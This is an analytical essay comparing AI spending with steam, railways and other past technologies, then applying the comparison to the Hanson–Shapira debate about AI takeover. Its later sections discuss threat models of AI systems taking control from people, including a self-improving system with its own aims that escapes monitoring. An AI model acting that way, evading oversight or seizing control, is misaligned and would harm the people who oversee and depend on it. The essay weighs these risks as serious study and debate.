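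The atomic bomb permanently changed war and diplomacy but left most of economic life as it was. Nuclear power, the main civilian use of the technology, supplies about 9% of the world's electricity, which other fuels could have supplied. Apollo had a narrower effect. NASA cancelled the last three planned landings in 1970, and the last astronauts left the Moon in December 1972. Apollo's broadest economic effect may have been to help the young chip industry grow. In 1963, the makers of its guidance computer were buying more than half of the integrated circuits produced in America.

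The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had a single customer, the American government, and made something that hardly anyone else could use. AI is more like the electric motor, which even a bakery could use. About a billion people use OpenAI's products alone. That wide use is a reason to expect broader effects than Apollo had, but it can't be inferred from the size of the spending.

### Steam's slow start

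Steam had the opposite history. Nicholas Crafts estimated its effect by growth accounting, which divides the growth of output per worker among its sources. In simplified form,

$$\text{steam's contribution} = s\,g_k + c\,g_a$$

where *s* is the share of national income that goes to the owners of steam engines, *g<sub>k</sub>* is the yearly growth in steam capital per worker, *c* is steam power's cost as a share of output, and *g<sub>a</sub>* is the yearly improvement in the engines. Even fast growth in engines contributes little while *s* and *c* are small.

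| Period | Steam's contribution to growth in British output per worker, percentage points a year | Total gain over the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | 0.4% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | 0.6% |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 | 4.1% |
| 1850–1870 | 0.41 | 8.5% |
| 1870–1910 | 0.31 | 13.2% |

By 1830, more than a century after Newcomen's first engine, steam had raised output per worker only about 1% above its 1760 level. The gain was small because Britain spent little on steam power. An engine of Watt's time cost roughly £20 a year per horsepower, including coal, so the 35,000 horsepower in use in 1800 cost about £700,000 a year, or 0.3% of national income. If steam power had become free, the users of those engines would have saved no more than that.

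Steam's contribution became substantial only after engineers developed high-pressure engines, which burned less coal and were light enough to move. Railways accounted for more than half of that contribution between 1830 and 1870.

Growth accounting may miss some of steam's effects. It measures what users gained from the engines but not, for example, the benefit to a city of having its factories close together. It may also leave out the benefit to households and ironworks of coal from mines that would have flooded without pumps. But these omissions would have to be very large to change the conclusion that steam contributed little to growth before 1830. Stephen Broadberry and other economic historians estimate that British GDP per person rose by about 70% between 1760 and 1840, and by Crafts's figures steam added about 3% to output per worker in those years. Most of the early growth therefore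 came from other things, including cotton machinery that ran on water power.

Steam eventually had a large effect, although its inputs in 1800 were small and the first eighty years of output data showed little of it. Similarly, modest inputs to AI, or a lack of measured effects in its first decades, wouldn't show that its eventual effect will be small.

### Crashes and what survived them

Railway investors often did badly. In Britain, railway shares fell by about two-thirds between 1845 and 1850. In the United States, the bank financing the Northern Pacific line failed in 1873 and set off a financial panic. After another panic in 1893, railways with about a quarter of the country's track went bankrupt.

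The American railway network kept growing anyway, from 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 164,000 in 1890 and 254,000 in 1916, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). Owners had abandoned about 63% of the peak mileage by 2020, but they did so decades after the boom, when cars and motorways had taken the traffic. GDP per person rose 2.8-fold over the railway era, from 1850 to 1910, and Wachter and Wachter conclude that the productivity gain from railways was large and real.

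The 2.8-fold rise is weak evidence for that, because steel, electricity and vast areas of new farmland came into use in the same years. The economic historian Robert Fogel calculated in 1964 that American output in 1890 would have been less than 5% lower without railways, since canals and wagons could have carried most of the freight. Richard Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg, who also counted what manufacturers gained from access to larger markets, later estimated that output would have been about a quarter lower. Both estimates imply a lasting gain. By Fogel's estimate, a year's gain would be little more than two years of the boom's spending, while by Hornbeck and Rotemberg's the gain would quickly repay all of it.

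Telecoms companies went through a shorter version of the same cycle. Their investment peaked in the late 1990s at about 1.5% of American GDP, according to Wachter and Wachter, and they laid far more fibre-optic cable than was needed at the time. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002. New owners bought much of the fibre cheaply, and internet traffic, including streamed video that few people could watch in 2000, eventually filled a good part of it.

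In both cases the equipment outlived its first owners, so later users could get it for less than it originally cost. AI chips probably won't last long enough for that, but the buildings, grid connections, trained models and what engineers learned would remain useful after a crash.

### What the spending reveals about expectations

Large investment is at least evidence of what investors expect. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, and Jonathan Wachter, who works at the investment firm Point72, used it to infer how much more productive the largest technology companies must believe AI has become. They rely on revealed preference, the principle that people's choices show what they believe or want. In this case, they assume that the companies would not knowingly spend money on projects that lose value. The calculation has four steps:

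1. The five hyperscalers spent $155 billion on long-lived assets in 2022. If they were only replacing what wore out, and a quarter of their capital wears out each year, they had $620 billion of capital.
2. They will have spent $2,452 billion between 2024 and 2027. This includes an estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027, for which none of them has published a plan.
3. A company keeps adding capital until the last dollar earns just enough to cover wear and the return that investors require. In the model, the best amount of capital then rises in proportion to productivity, so if productivity is multiplied by *m*, capital is too.
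4. Over the four years, the companies replace one year's wear on the old capital, expand it *m*-fold, and replace three years' wear on the larger amount. Their total investment *I*, starting from capital *K*<sub>0</sub> that wears out at the rate *δ*, is therefore

$$I = K_0\,(\delta + m - 1 + 3\delta m)$$

With *I* at 2,452, *K*<sub>0</sub> at 620 and *δ* at 0.25, *m* is about 2.7. The companies are spending as if the productivity of their AI business had almost tripled. In the model, that business started at 3.1% of American output, so multiplying it by 2.7 adds about 5% to GDP.

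Wachter and Wachter then consider further jumps of the same size. They assume a 50% chance of a jump in 2029 and again in 2030, and calculate how much AI would add to GDP, beyond ordinary growth, in each case.

| Further jumps | Probability | AI's share of output | Extra cumulative GDP growth, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 8% | 5.4 |
| One | 50% | 19% | 19.7 |
| Two | 25% | 39% | 58.2 |

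The paper presents these as gains by 2030, but the highest figure assumes that companies have already installed all the capital they want. In the version of the model with delays, companies close only a third of the gap between the capital they have and the capital they want each year, and the paper's introduction gives a lower figure of about 40 points for the case with two jumps.

Only the 5.4 points come from investment data. Wachter and Wachter assumed the 50% chances because 50% represents the greatest possible uncertainty, and they cite the wide spread of published AI forecasts in support. The range from 5 to 58 therefore mostly reflects how much would change if AI improved in further jumps, and the spending of 2024 to 2027 doesn't show that it will.

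The low figure depends on assumptions too. It implies that $1.05 trillion of extra capital will produce about $1.26 trillion of extra output a year, or $1.20 for each dollar. Owners need 40 cents a year for each dollar of capital, 25 to cover wear and 15 as their return, and the $1.20 follows from assuming that they receive a third of output, as in the economy as a whole. But capital accounts for about 77% of AI's yearly costs. If owners received 77% of the output, each dollar would have to produce only 52 cents, and the gain would be a little over 2% of GDP. Some of that gain would also arise abroad, because the companies' spending is worldwide.

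Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers could be wrong, as they were about fibre in the late 1990s. The same method applied to telecoms companies in 1999 would have shown that they expected a large rise in productivity, and many of them went bankrupt. A race can also push spending too high, because each company may invest as if it will win most of the market, which they cannot all do. Wachter and Wachter therefore repeated the calculation for each company as though it would be the only survivor, and the implied jump in productivity was still twofold for Amazon and sixfold for Oracle. Managers could also invest less than the technology justifies, either out of caution or to keep prices high.

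Even their lowest estimate is well above those from economists who start with the tasks that workers do. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. He based his estimate on what AI could do at the time, while the investment estimate is based on what companies think they are buying. AI's progress since 2024 and overinvestment could each explain part of the gap.

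### The revenue that would justify it

Companies also have to earn the money back. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that the AI industry would need about $3.7 trillion of annual revenue by 2032 to give investors in American data centres the return they expect, according to CNA. OpenAI and Anthropic together now earn about $100 billion a year, so revenue would have to grow by roughly 80% a year. His October revision lowered the projected investment and put the required revenue at $3.55 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026).

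That is about 9% of American GDP in 2032, as much as Americans would spend on food, according to a Wall Street Journal article discussed in Talking Points Memo's *Yet More …*. It is close to the 8% of output that AI reaches in Wachter and Wachter's lowest case. The agreement adds little support for either figure, because both calculations start from the same companies' spending and estimate what would be needed to pay for it.

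The comparison with $100 billion exaggerates the gap because it leaves out what Microsoft, Google, Meta and others earn from AI, for example through cloud services and better-targeted advertisements. If all AI revenue were already $300 billion, it would have to grow by about 52% a year, which is still very fast for such a large industry. Customers abroad would also pay part of the total, so Americans wouldn't have to spend 9% of their output on AI.

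Falling prices make the $3.7 trillion target harder to reach. If competition halves the price of an AI service, the industry has to sell twice as much of it to earn the same revenue. But low prices are good for customers, and AI could change the economy a great deal while its owners lose money, as railways did. Missing the target would therefore show that investors had overpaid, but not that AI's effects were small.

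A fall in expected revenue is more dangerous now that companies increasingly borrow, because it would hit lenders as well as shareholders. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, the hyperscalers' capital expenditure is on course to exceed the cash from their operations in 2026 for the first time, though he doesn't think a crisis is imminent.

### What the output figures show so far

AI can raise GDP in two ways. Building a data centre adds to GDP as investment in the year it happens, as building a hotel would, even if nobody ever uses it. Using AI raises GDP only if people produce more or better things with it. The industrial revolution came from using new technology, so only GDP growth from using AI can show whether AI is becoming a similar transition.

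Building AI infrastructure already adds visibly to American growth, though estimates of how much vary widely with the method. Jason Furman calculated that without data centres and information-processing technology, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half of 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Van Nieuwerburgh told Columbia Business School that the country would "basically be in a recession" without data centres. Wachter and Wachter cite a lower estimate, from February 2026, that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2% growth in American GDP over the year to the end of 2025, or a little over 0.4 percentage points.

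Furman's calculation removes all spending on information technology, much of which isn't for AI, and doesn't subtract imported equipment. In a July 2026 Federal Reserve note, Soto and colleagues do subtract imports and still find that AI-related investment, including software, added meaningfully to growth from the start of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. But the net effect varied widely from quarter to quarter, and when imports rose sharply they cancelled much of the gain. Without the AI investment, other companies might also have invested more, because lower demand from data centres for credit and electricity might have reduced interest rates and power prices.

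Evidence for the effect of using AI is much weaker. Soto and colleagues report that experiments consistently find AI tools make people faster at particular tasks. To see whether these gains raise productivity across whole industries, they sorted American industries by how exposed their work is to AI. Output per hour grows faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance, information and professional services, but the differences in growth between groups have stayed much the same over time, whereas an effect of AI should have widened them.

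One reason may be that a task is only part of a job. If a programmer writes code twice as fast but a colleague still takes a week to review it, the company releases the software only slightly sooner. Many firms also still use AI only lightly, according to some surveys, though the Census Bureau's survey shows a rising share of firms using it, especially large ones.

Adopting a technology can even lower measured productivity for a time, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. If the baker spends a month reorganising her kitchen around new ovens, she sells less bread, and measured output per hour falls because the statistics don't count the reorganisation as output. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, forecasts the same pattern for AI while firms spend heavily on data systems and new ways of working.

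An essay published by the IMF in March 2026 argues that GDP data overstate AI's immediate contribution, because they count huge capital outlays, and understate its broader effect, because they miss productivity gains that spread to other industries. Statisticians often estimate the output of services from revenue. If AI halves the cost of drafting a contract and the price also halves, a law firm that drafts twice as many contracts earns the same revenue, so its output may appear unchanged.

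These explanations are plausible, and steam shows how long a real effect can take to appear. But the same explanations could be used to defend a technology that never became productive. They would be more convincing if they came with an estimate of how large a gain the statistics could miss, and for how long. Wachter and Wachter's lowest case offers a rough test. Under it, AI would add about 0.8 percentage points a year to growth between 2024 and 2030, almost twice what steam added at its peak. At first, much of that growth could come from building AI infrastructure. But if companies are right about what they are buying, the industries most exposed to AI should start to grow faster than the others within the next few years.

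## What the comparison implies for the dispute about AI risk

The commenter never claimed that AI will transform the world because so many people and chips go into it. The comparison was one step in a reply to Hanson, who found it hard to believe that a tiny part of the world could suddenly outgrow all the rest. Written out in full, the reply has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Modern humans, farming and industry each began with a small group of people.
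2. Those groups, or their ways of life, took over the world.
3. The people, capital, energy and land that go into AI are at least as large as what those groups had.
4. So AI's present size is no reason to doubt that it could take over too.

The groups were small in absolute numbers, but not all were small relative to the rest of humanity. Britain had about 1% of the world's people in 1801. Early farmers made up 2% to 20% and lived in several regions, which fits Hanson's remark about large parts of the world exploding together.

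The premise about taking over the world is that either a new way of life or the group that first adopts it takes over. The new way of life took over in all three cases, but the first group's descendants replaced most other people only in the case of modern humans and, across much of Europe, farmers. The argument for fearing human extinction depends on the group itself taking over, and there is one clear historical example of that and one partial example.

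The premise that AI development rivals past transitions in inputs holds in absolute amounts, except for land, but fails against early farming when inputs are measured as shares of the world total. The conclusion hardly depends on this premise. If a few thousand migrants were enough, a shortage of people can't rule out a takeover, even if AI employed a tenth as many people as it does. A small share of the world's workers and energy can't rule one out either, since Britain's mills and mines had well under 1% of both.

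A bigger weakness is that the commenter picked three groups because they won. Many other small groups had a new tool or crop and never spread beyond their own area. Small size doesn't prevent a takeover, but it doesn't make one likely either. Hanson could accept this and keep his doubt, which rests on how rarely takeovers happen. The small number of cases is a bigger problem for Hanson than for the commenter, because one good example is enough to show that something is possible, but a forecast requires a pattern. In the abstract of his growth paper, Hanson wrote that the record only "weakly suggests" a faster mode within a century.

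### One company beside the field

Hanson's doubt was about a single venture, but the commenter answered with a total for the whole field. OpenAI and Anthropic are the largest companies that do little except AI, and OpenAI has published its computing capacity, which was about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, three times the year before. If it tripled again, it would reach about 6 gigawatts in 2026, and the equipment would cost about $250 billion at Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion per gigawatt. The fuel and land estimates below use the same rates as those for the whole field. OpenAI planned to reach 8,000 staff, and the larger staff figure adds a share of the field's workforce in proportion to computing capacity.

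| Input | OpenAI, 2026 (estimate) | All of AI, 2026 | OpenAI's share of the world | AI's share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 8,000; 200,000 with suppliers | 1.6 million | 0.0002%; 0.006% with suppliers | 0.04% |
| Capital, against a year's world output | $250 billion | $1.8 trillion | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Fuel, terawatt-hours a year | 63 | 500 | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| Campuses, square kilometres | 21 | 170 | 0.00001% | 0.0001% |

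Hanson described the venture as tiny compared with the world economy, so the company's share of the world is the relevant figure, and it supports him. Individual projects are smaller still. Nvidia's $105 billion commitment to AI infrastructure in Ohio, reported in The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), is less than 0.1% of a year's world output.

In absolute amounts, though, even one company compares well with early British industry. OpenAI and its suppliers use more workers than Britain's mills and mines did in 1800, over 100 times as much capital, about 12 times as much fuel and a quarter as much land. But they use a smaller share of the world's workforce, capital, energy and land than the mills and mines did.

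The total for the whole field also includes the venture's rivals. Hanson's scenario requires that nobody else can use the key innovation or stop the system that has it. By the estimate above, about seven-eighths of AI's computing capacity serves companies other than OpenAI, and they would have strong reasons to resist an OpenAI system that was trying to seize control. A larger field therefore makes AI as a whole look more formidable but makes a lone winner less likely.

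The field total is the right figure for a different fear, that many AI systems from many companies will take control away from people. Liron Shapira, who answered Hanson in 2023 and now hosts the podcast Doom Debates, seems to have this fear more than the other. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, he gives a 50% chance of doom but only 10% to "foom", the sudden explosion in Hanson's scenario, so at least 40 of the 50 points must come from slower routes. In a June 2026 public debate, published as *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?*, he argued that godlike AI is coming soon and that nobody will align the first such systems. He also argued that even with aligned systems "the equilibrium is lethal", a danger that doesn't require any single venture to win.

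### Speed and imitation

The earlier takeovers were slow. Neanderthals lived alongside modern humans for several thousand years, and steam engines ran for more than a century before they added much to British output. If AI took that long, people would have plenty of time to correct mistakes.

But human reproduction and training set much of that earlier pace. It takes about twenty years to raise a farmer, while a company can run as many copies of a finished model as its chips allow. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect companies to run millions of copies of a powerful system as soon as they have trained it, whereas building millions of humanoid robots would take years, even with a perfect design. Copying therefore removes the delay in producing skilled minds but not in producing buildings, machines and power stations.

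Innovations also spread beyond the people who first had them, as farming did to some foragers and spinning machines did to America. Prakash Narayanan, an investor turned podcast host, made a version of this objection in a November 2026 debate, *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*. He expects AI to start improving itself within a year, yet puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero", because AI is a game with many players and someone has to pay for every data centre. This is a reasonable argument against one AI getting far ahead of the others, but it doesn't justify a probability of zero because it leaves open what many AIs might do together.

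In a July 2024 debate, Hanson told Shapira that growth comes from inventing things and spreading them, and that the spreading usually matters more. Shapira replied in his written analysis, *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate*, that spreading would take less than a millisecond inside one giant AI, so on Hanson's own theory growth should explode. Shapira's argument works for knowledge that stays within the system. A better oven design could reach every copy of a model at once, but bakers would still have to buy the ovens and rearrange their kitchens. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, bases a gradualist view on such delays. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he allows that self-improving AI could break the pattern.

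### Substitutes and complements

Hanson's growth paper offers his critics some help here, because in it farming strongly substituted for hunting, while industry complemented farming. His formula for combining an old mode *x* with a new mode *y* shows how much sharper that made the change to farming. The new mode's weight in total growth is

$$s = \frac{y^a}{x^a + y^a}$$

For *s* to rise from 10% to 90%, $(y/x)^a$ has to grow 81-fold, so *y* has to grow by a factor of $81^{1/a}$ relative to *x*. That factor is about 6 (2.6 doublings) for farming, where *a* is 2.4, and about $2 \times 10^{20}$ (67 doublings) for industry, where *a* is 0.094.

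| New mode | Doubling time | Changeover as a substitute | Changeover as a complement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 909 years | 2,400 years (Hanson's fit) | – |
| Industry | 6.3 years | – | 430 years (Hanson's fit) |
| AI, if the economy came to double every two months | 2 months | 5 months | 11 to 12 years |

Shapira attributes a doubling time of two months to Hanson's main scenario. The complement case gives a changeover close to the decade that Hanson expects, and when he illustrated the next transition in his paper, he assumed it would complement the present economy as strongly as industry had complemented farming. If AI instead substituted for the present economy as farming did for hunting, the same formula would give a changeover of months, much closer to what people worried about AI risk fear.

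Nobody knows whether AI will complement people or substitute for them. It complements them while it helps them do their jobs and depends on them to build its data centres. It becomes a substitute if it can do whole jobs without them and competes with them for electricity and land. The two exponents are thin evidence, since each comes from a single transition and measures how quickly total output changed, not what happened to the hunters. Still, farming was the transition with strong substitution, and it was also the one in which newcomers replaced most of the people across much of Europe.

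### How fast the physical inputs could grow

More than half of AI's $1.8 trillion of capital dates from 2026, so the stock has recently doubled in about a year. Companies did this by buying from the rest of the economy, and they can't keep up that pace for long. To keep doubling the stock every year, even if nothing wore out, they would have to invest $1.8 trillion in 2027, $3.6 trillion in 2028 and nearly $29 trillion in 2031. World investment in everything, including houses and roads, is about a quarter of world output, or roughly $30 trillion a year. Hanson was describing this kind of limit when he wrote that processes growing much faster than the economy almost always slow down as they come up against its size. Very rarely, he added, such a process changes the economy so much that the whole economy starts to grow as fast as the process does.

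Davidson and Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, describe how AI might do that. They expect it to happen in stages:

1. AI directs human workers. Better instructions might double what each worker produces, better management might triple what firms produce, and people who leave office jobs might double the manual workforce. Together that makes about a tenfold rise in physical output.
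2. Robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories. The number of robots doubles about once a year at first, compared with six years for the most recent doubling.
3. Machines on a molecular scale do the building, and doubling times might fall to days or weeks. Fruit flies and rats, which multiply that fast, are the evidence that it is physically possible.

The first stage fits Hanson's complement, because AI needs human hands, and the next fits his substitute.

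The one-year estimate for robots comes from American manufacturing, which adds about $2.6 trillion of value a year using $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines. If factories made only more factories, they could reproduce themselves in about two years, and Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could cut this by a factor of two to four. As a check, they suppose that a humanoid robot costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, enough to cover its price in five months. They lengthen this to about a year because production at that scale would also require new factories.

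Both calculations are optimistic. Factories depend on mines, power stations and railways that aren't counted in manufacturing's $5.4 trillion, and these would have to double too. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note, and in one place they give the first doubling time as a few years instead of one year. They also accept that one kind of equipment that improves slowly could hold back everything else.

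The world's physical capital is worth perhaps three years of output, or $350 trillion. With capital doubling every year, AI would take about 7.6 years to reach that from its current $1.8 trillion, and OpenAI would take about 10.5 years from its $250 billion. If the growth rate also doubled after every three doublings of capital, the middle of the range that Davidson and Hadshar consider likely, the times would shrink to about five years for the field and five and a half for the company. So if growth of this kind ever began, the gap between one venture and the whole field, which is central to much of the dispute, would make a difference of a few years at most. But it can't begin until robots can build factories without people, and AI's present capital is mostly chips, which can't build anything.

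Economists who expect a lot from AI still doubt that growth will be so fast. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in AI's abilities is already under way, but they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4% to 5% as a baseline. The Korea Times article gives a simple version of the reasoning. Manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20% of the American and British economies, so doubling their productivity would raise total output by only 20%. This calculation assumes that AI will do little for building, cooking or nursing. Davidson and Hadshar assume that robots will eventually do all of these, so the two sides disagree mainly about when machines will be able to do physical work well.

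### Hanson's case and Shapira's reply

Hanson's best argument is about how growth spreads. He told Shapira in 2024 that small parts of the world struggle to grow much faster than the whole. Some civilisations have done so for a time and then declined. The longest runs of steady growth have been in the world as a whole, whose parts trade and copy from each other. He therefore expects the next acceleration to be worldwide and visible in growth statistics over perhaps five years. He would watch the share of jobs that AI does, and he thought it "not at all crazy" that people would still do some jobs better than AI in 2100.

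He also restated his 2023 list of what a lone AI would need in order to destroy humanity, this time as seven steps that run from rapid self-improvement to a lack of opposition from other AIs. If each had a 50% chance and all were independent, the chance of the whole would be

$$0.5^7 \approx 0.8\%$$

Shapira objected that one can make almost anything look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps, and that these steps are correlated. A system that had improved a thousandfold and had its own aims would probably have already escaped monitoring. If the first step had a 50% chance and each later one had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all seven would be $0.5 \times 0.8^6$, or about 13%. Hanson's low figure therefore depends mostly on treating the steps as independent. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira put the chance of doom at about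 50% and Hanson's estimate at under 1%.

Shapira's better reply is that a group shares in the world's growth only while it has something useful to offer or while others care about it. Apes lost their habitat as humanity grew. Horses were part of the economy until engines took over their work, and then their numbers stopped growing with it. Shapira can therefore accept Hanson's whole record and still hold that people would be exposed if AI became a substitute for them and did not care about them.

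Hanson answered that people, unlike animals, can watch for threats and organise against them. That is a real difference, but it only helps if the warning comes early enough. Shapira compares people waiting for job statistics to a tiger species that notices the industrial revolution and has a few decades to adapt, when evolution needs hundreds of thousands of years. AI could also transform AI research before it takes most jobs, and a change inside a few small laboratories would hardly show in national employment figures.

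Hanson has since put more weight on an argument that doesn't depend on growth. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* he writes that evolved creatures are wary of rivals who live alongside them but indulgent towards descendants, even very different ones. He argues that future AIs are our descendants because they inherit our culture. He added in *Beware Othering AIs* (September 2026) that people who see AIs as natural barbarians are repeating an old mistake about outsiders. He notes that slaveholders also predicted that freed slaves would kill everyone.

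If Hanson is right, the commenter's example of the other hominids is the wrong comparison, because Neanderthals were rivals of modern humans, whereas AIs that took over from people would be closer to heirs. But parents who indulge their children usually expect to survive their children's growing up. Hanson defines "descendant" so broadly that a novel counts as a descendant of its author, and a descendant in that sense would not necessarily treat the people still alive well.

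Hanson suspects that his critics really object to what AIs are made of. Many of them say that AI would change society too fast, so he asked people on X whether they would mind a technology that sped up social change tenfold by producing human adults in two years instead of twenty. As he reports in *OK If Kids Grow Up Fast?*, only about 14% would. His poll respondents are not a random sample, and the question leaves out Shapira's worry that the new arrivals would be far more capable than existing people and might not care what happens to them.
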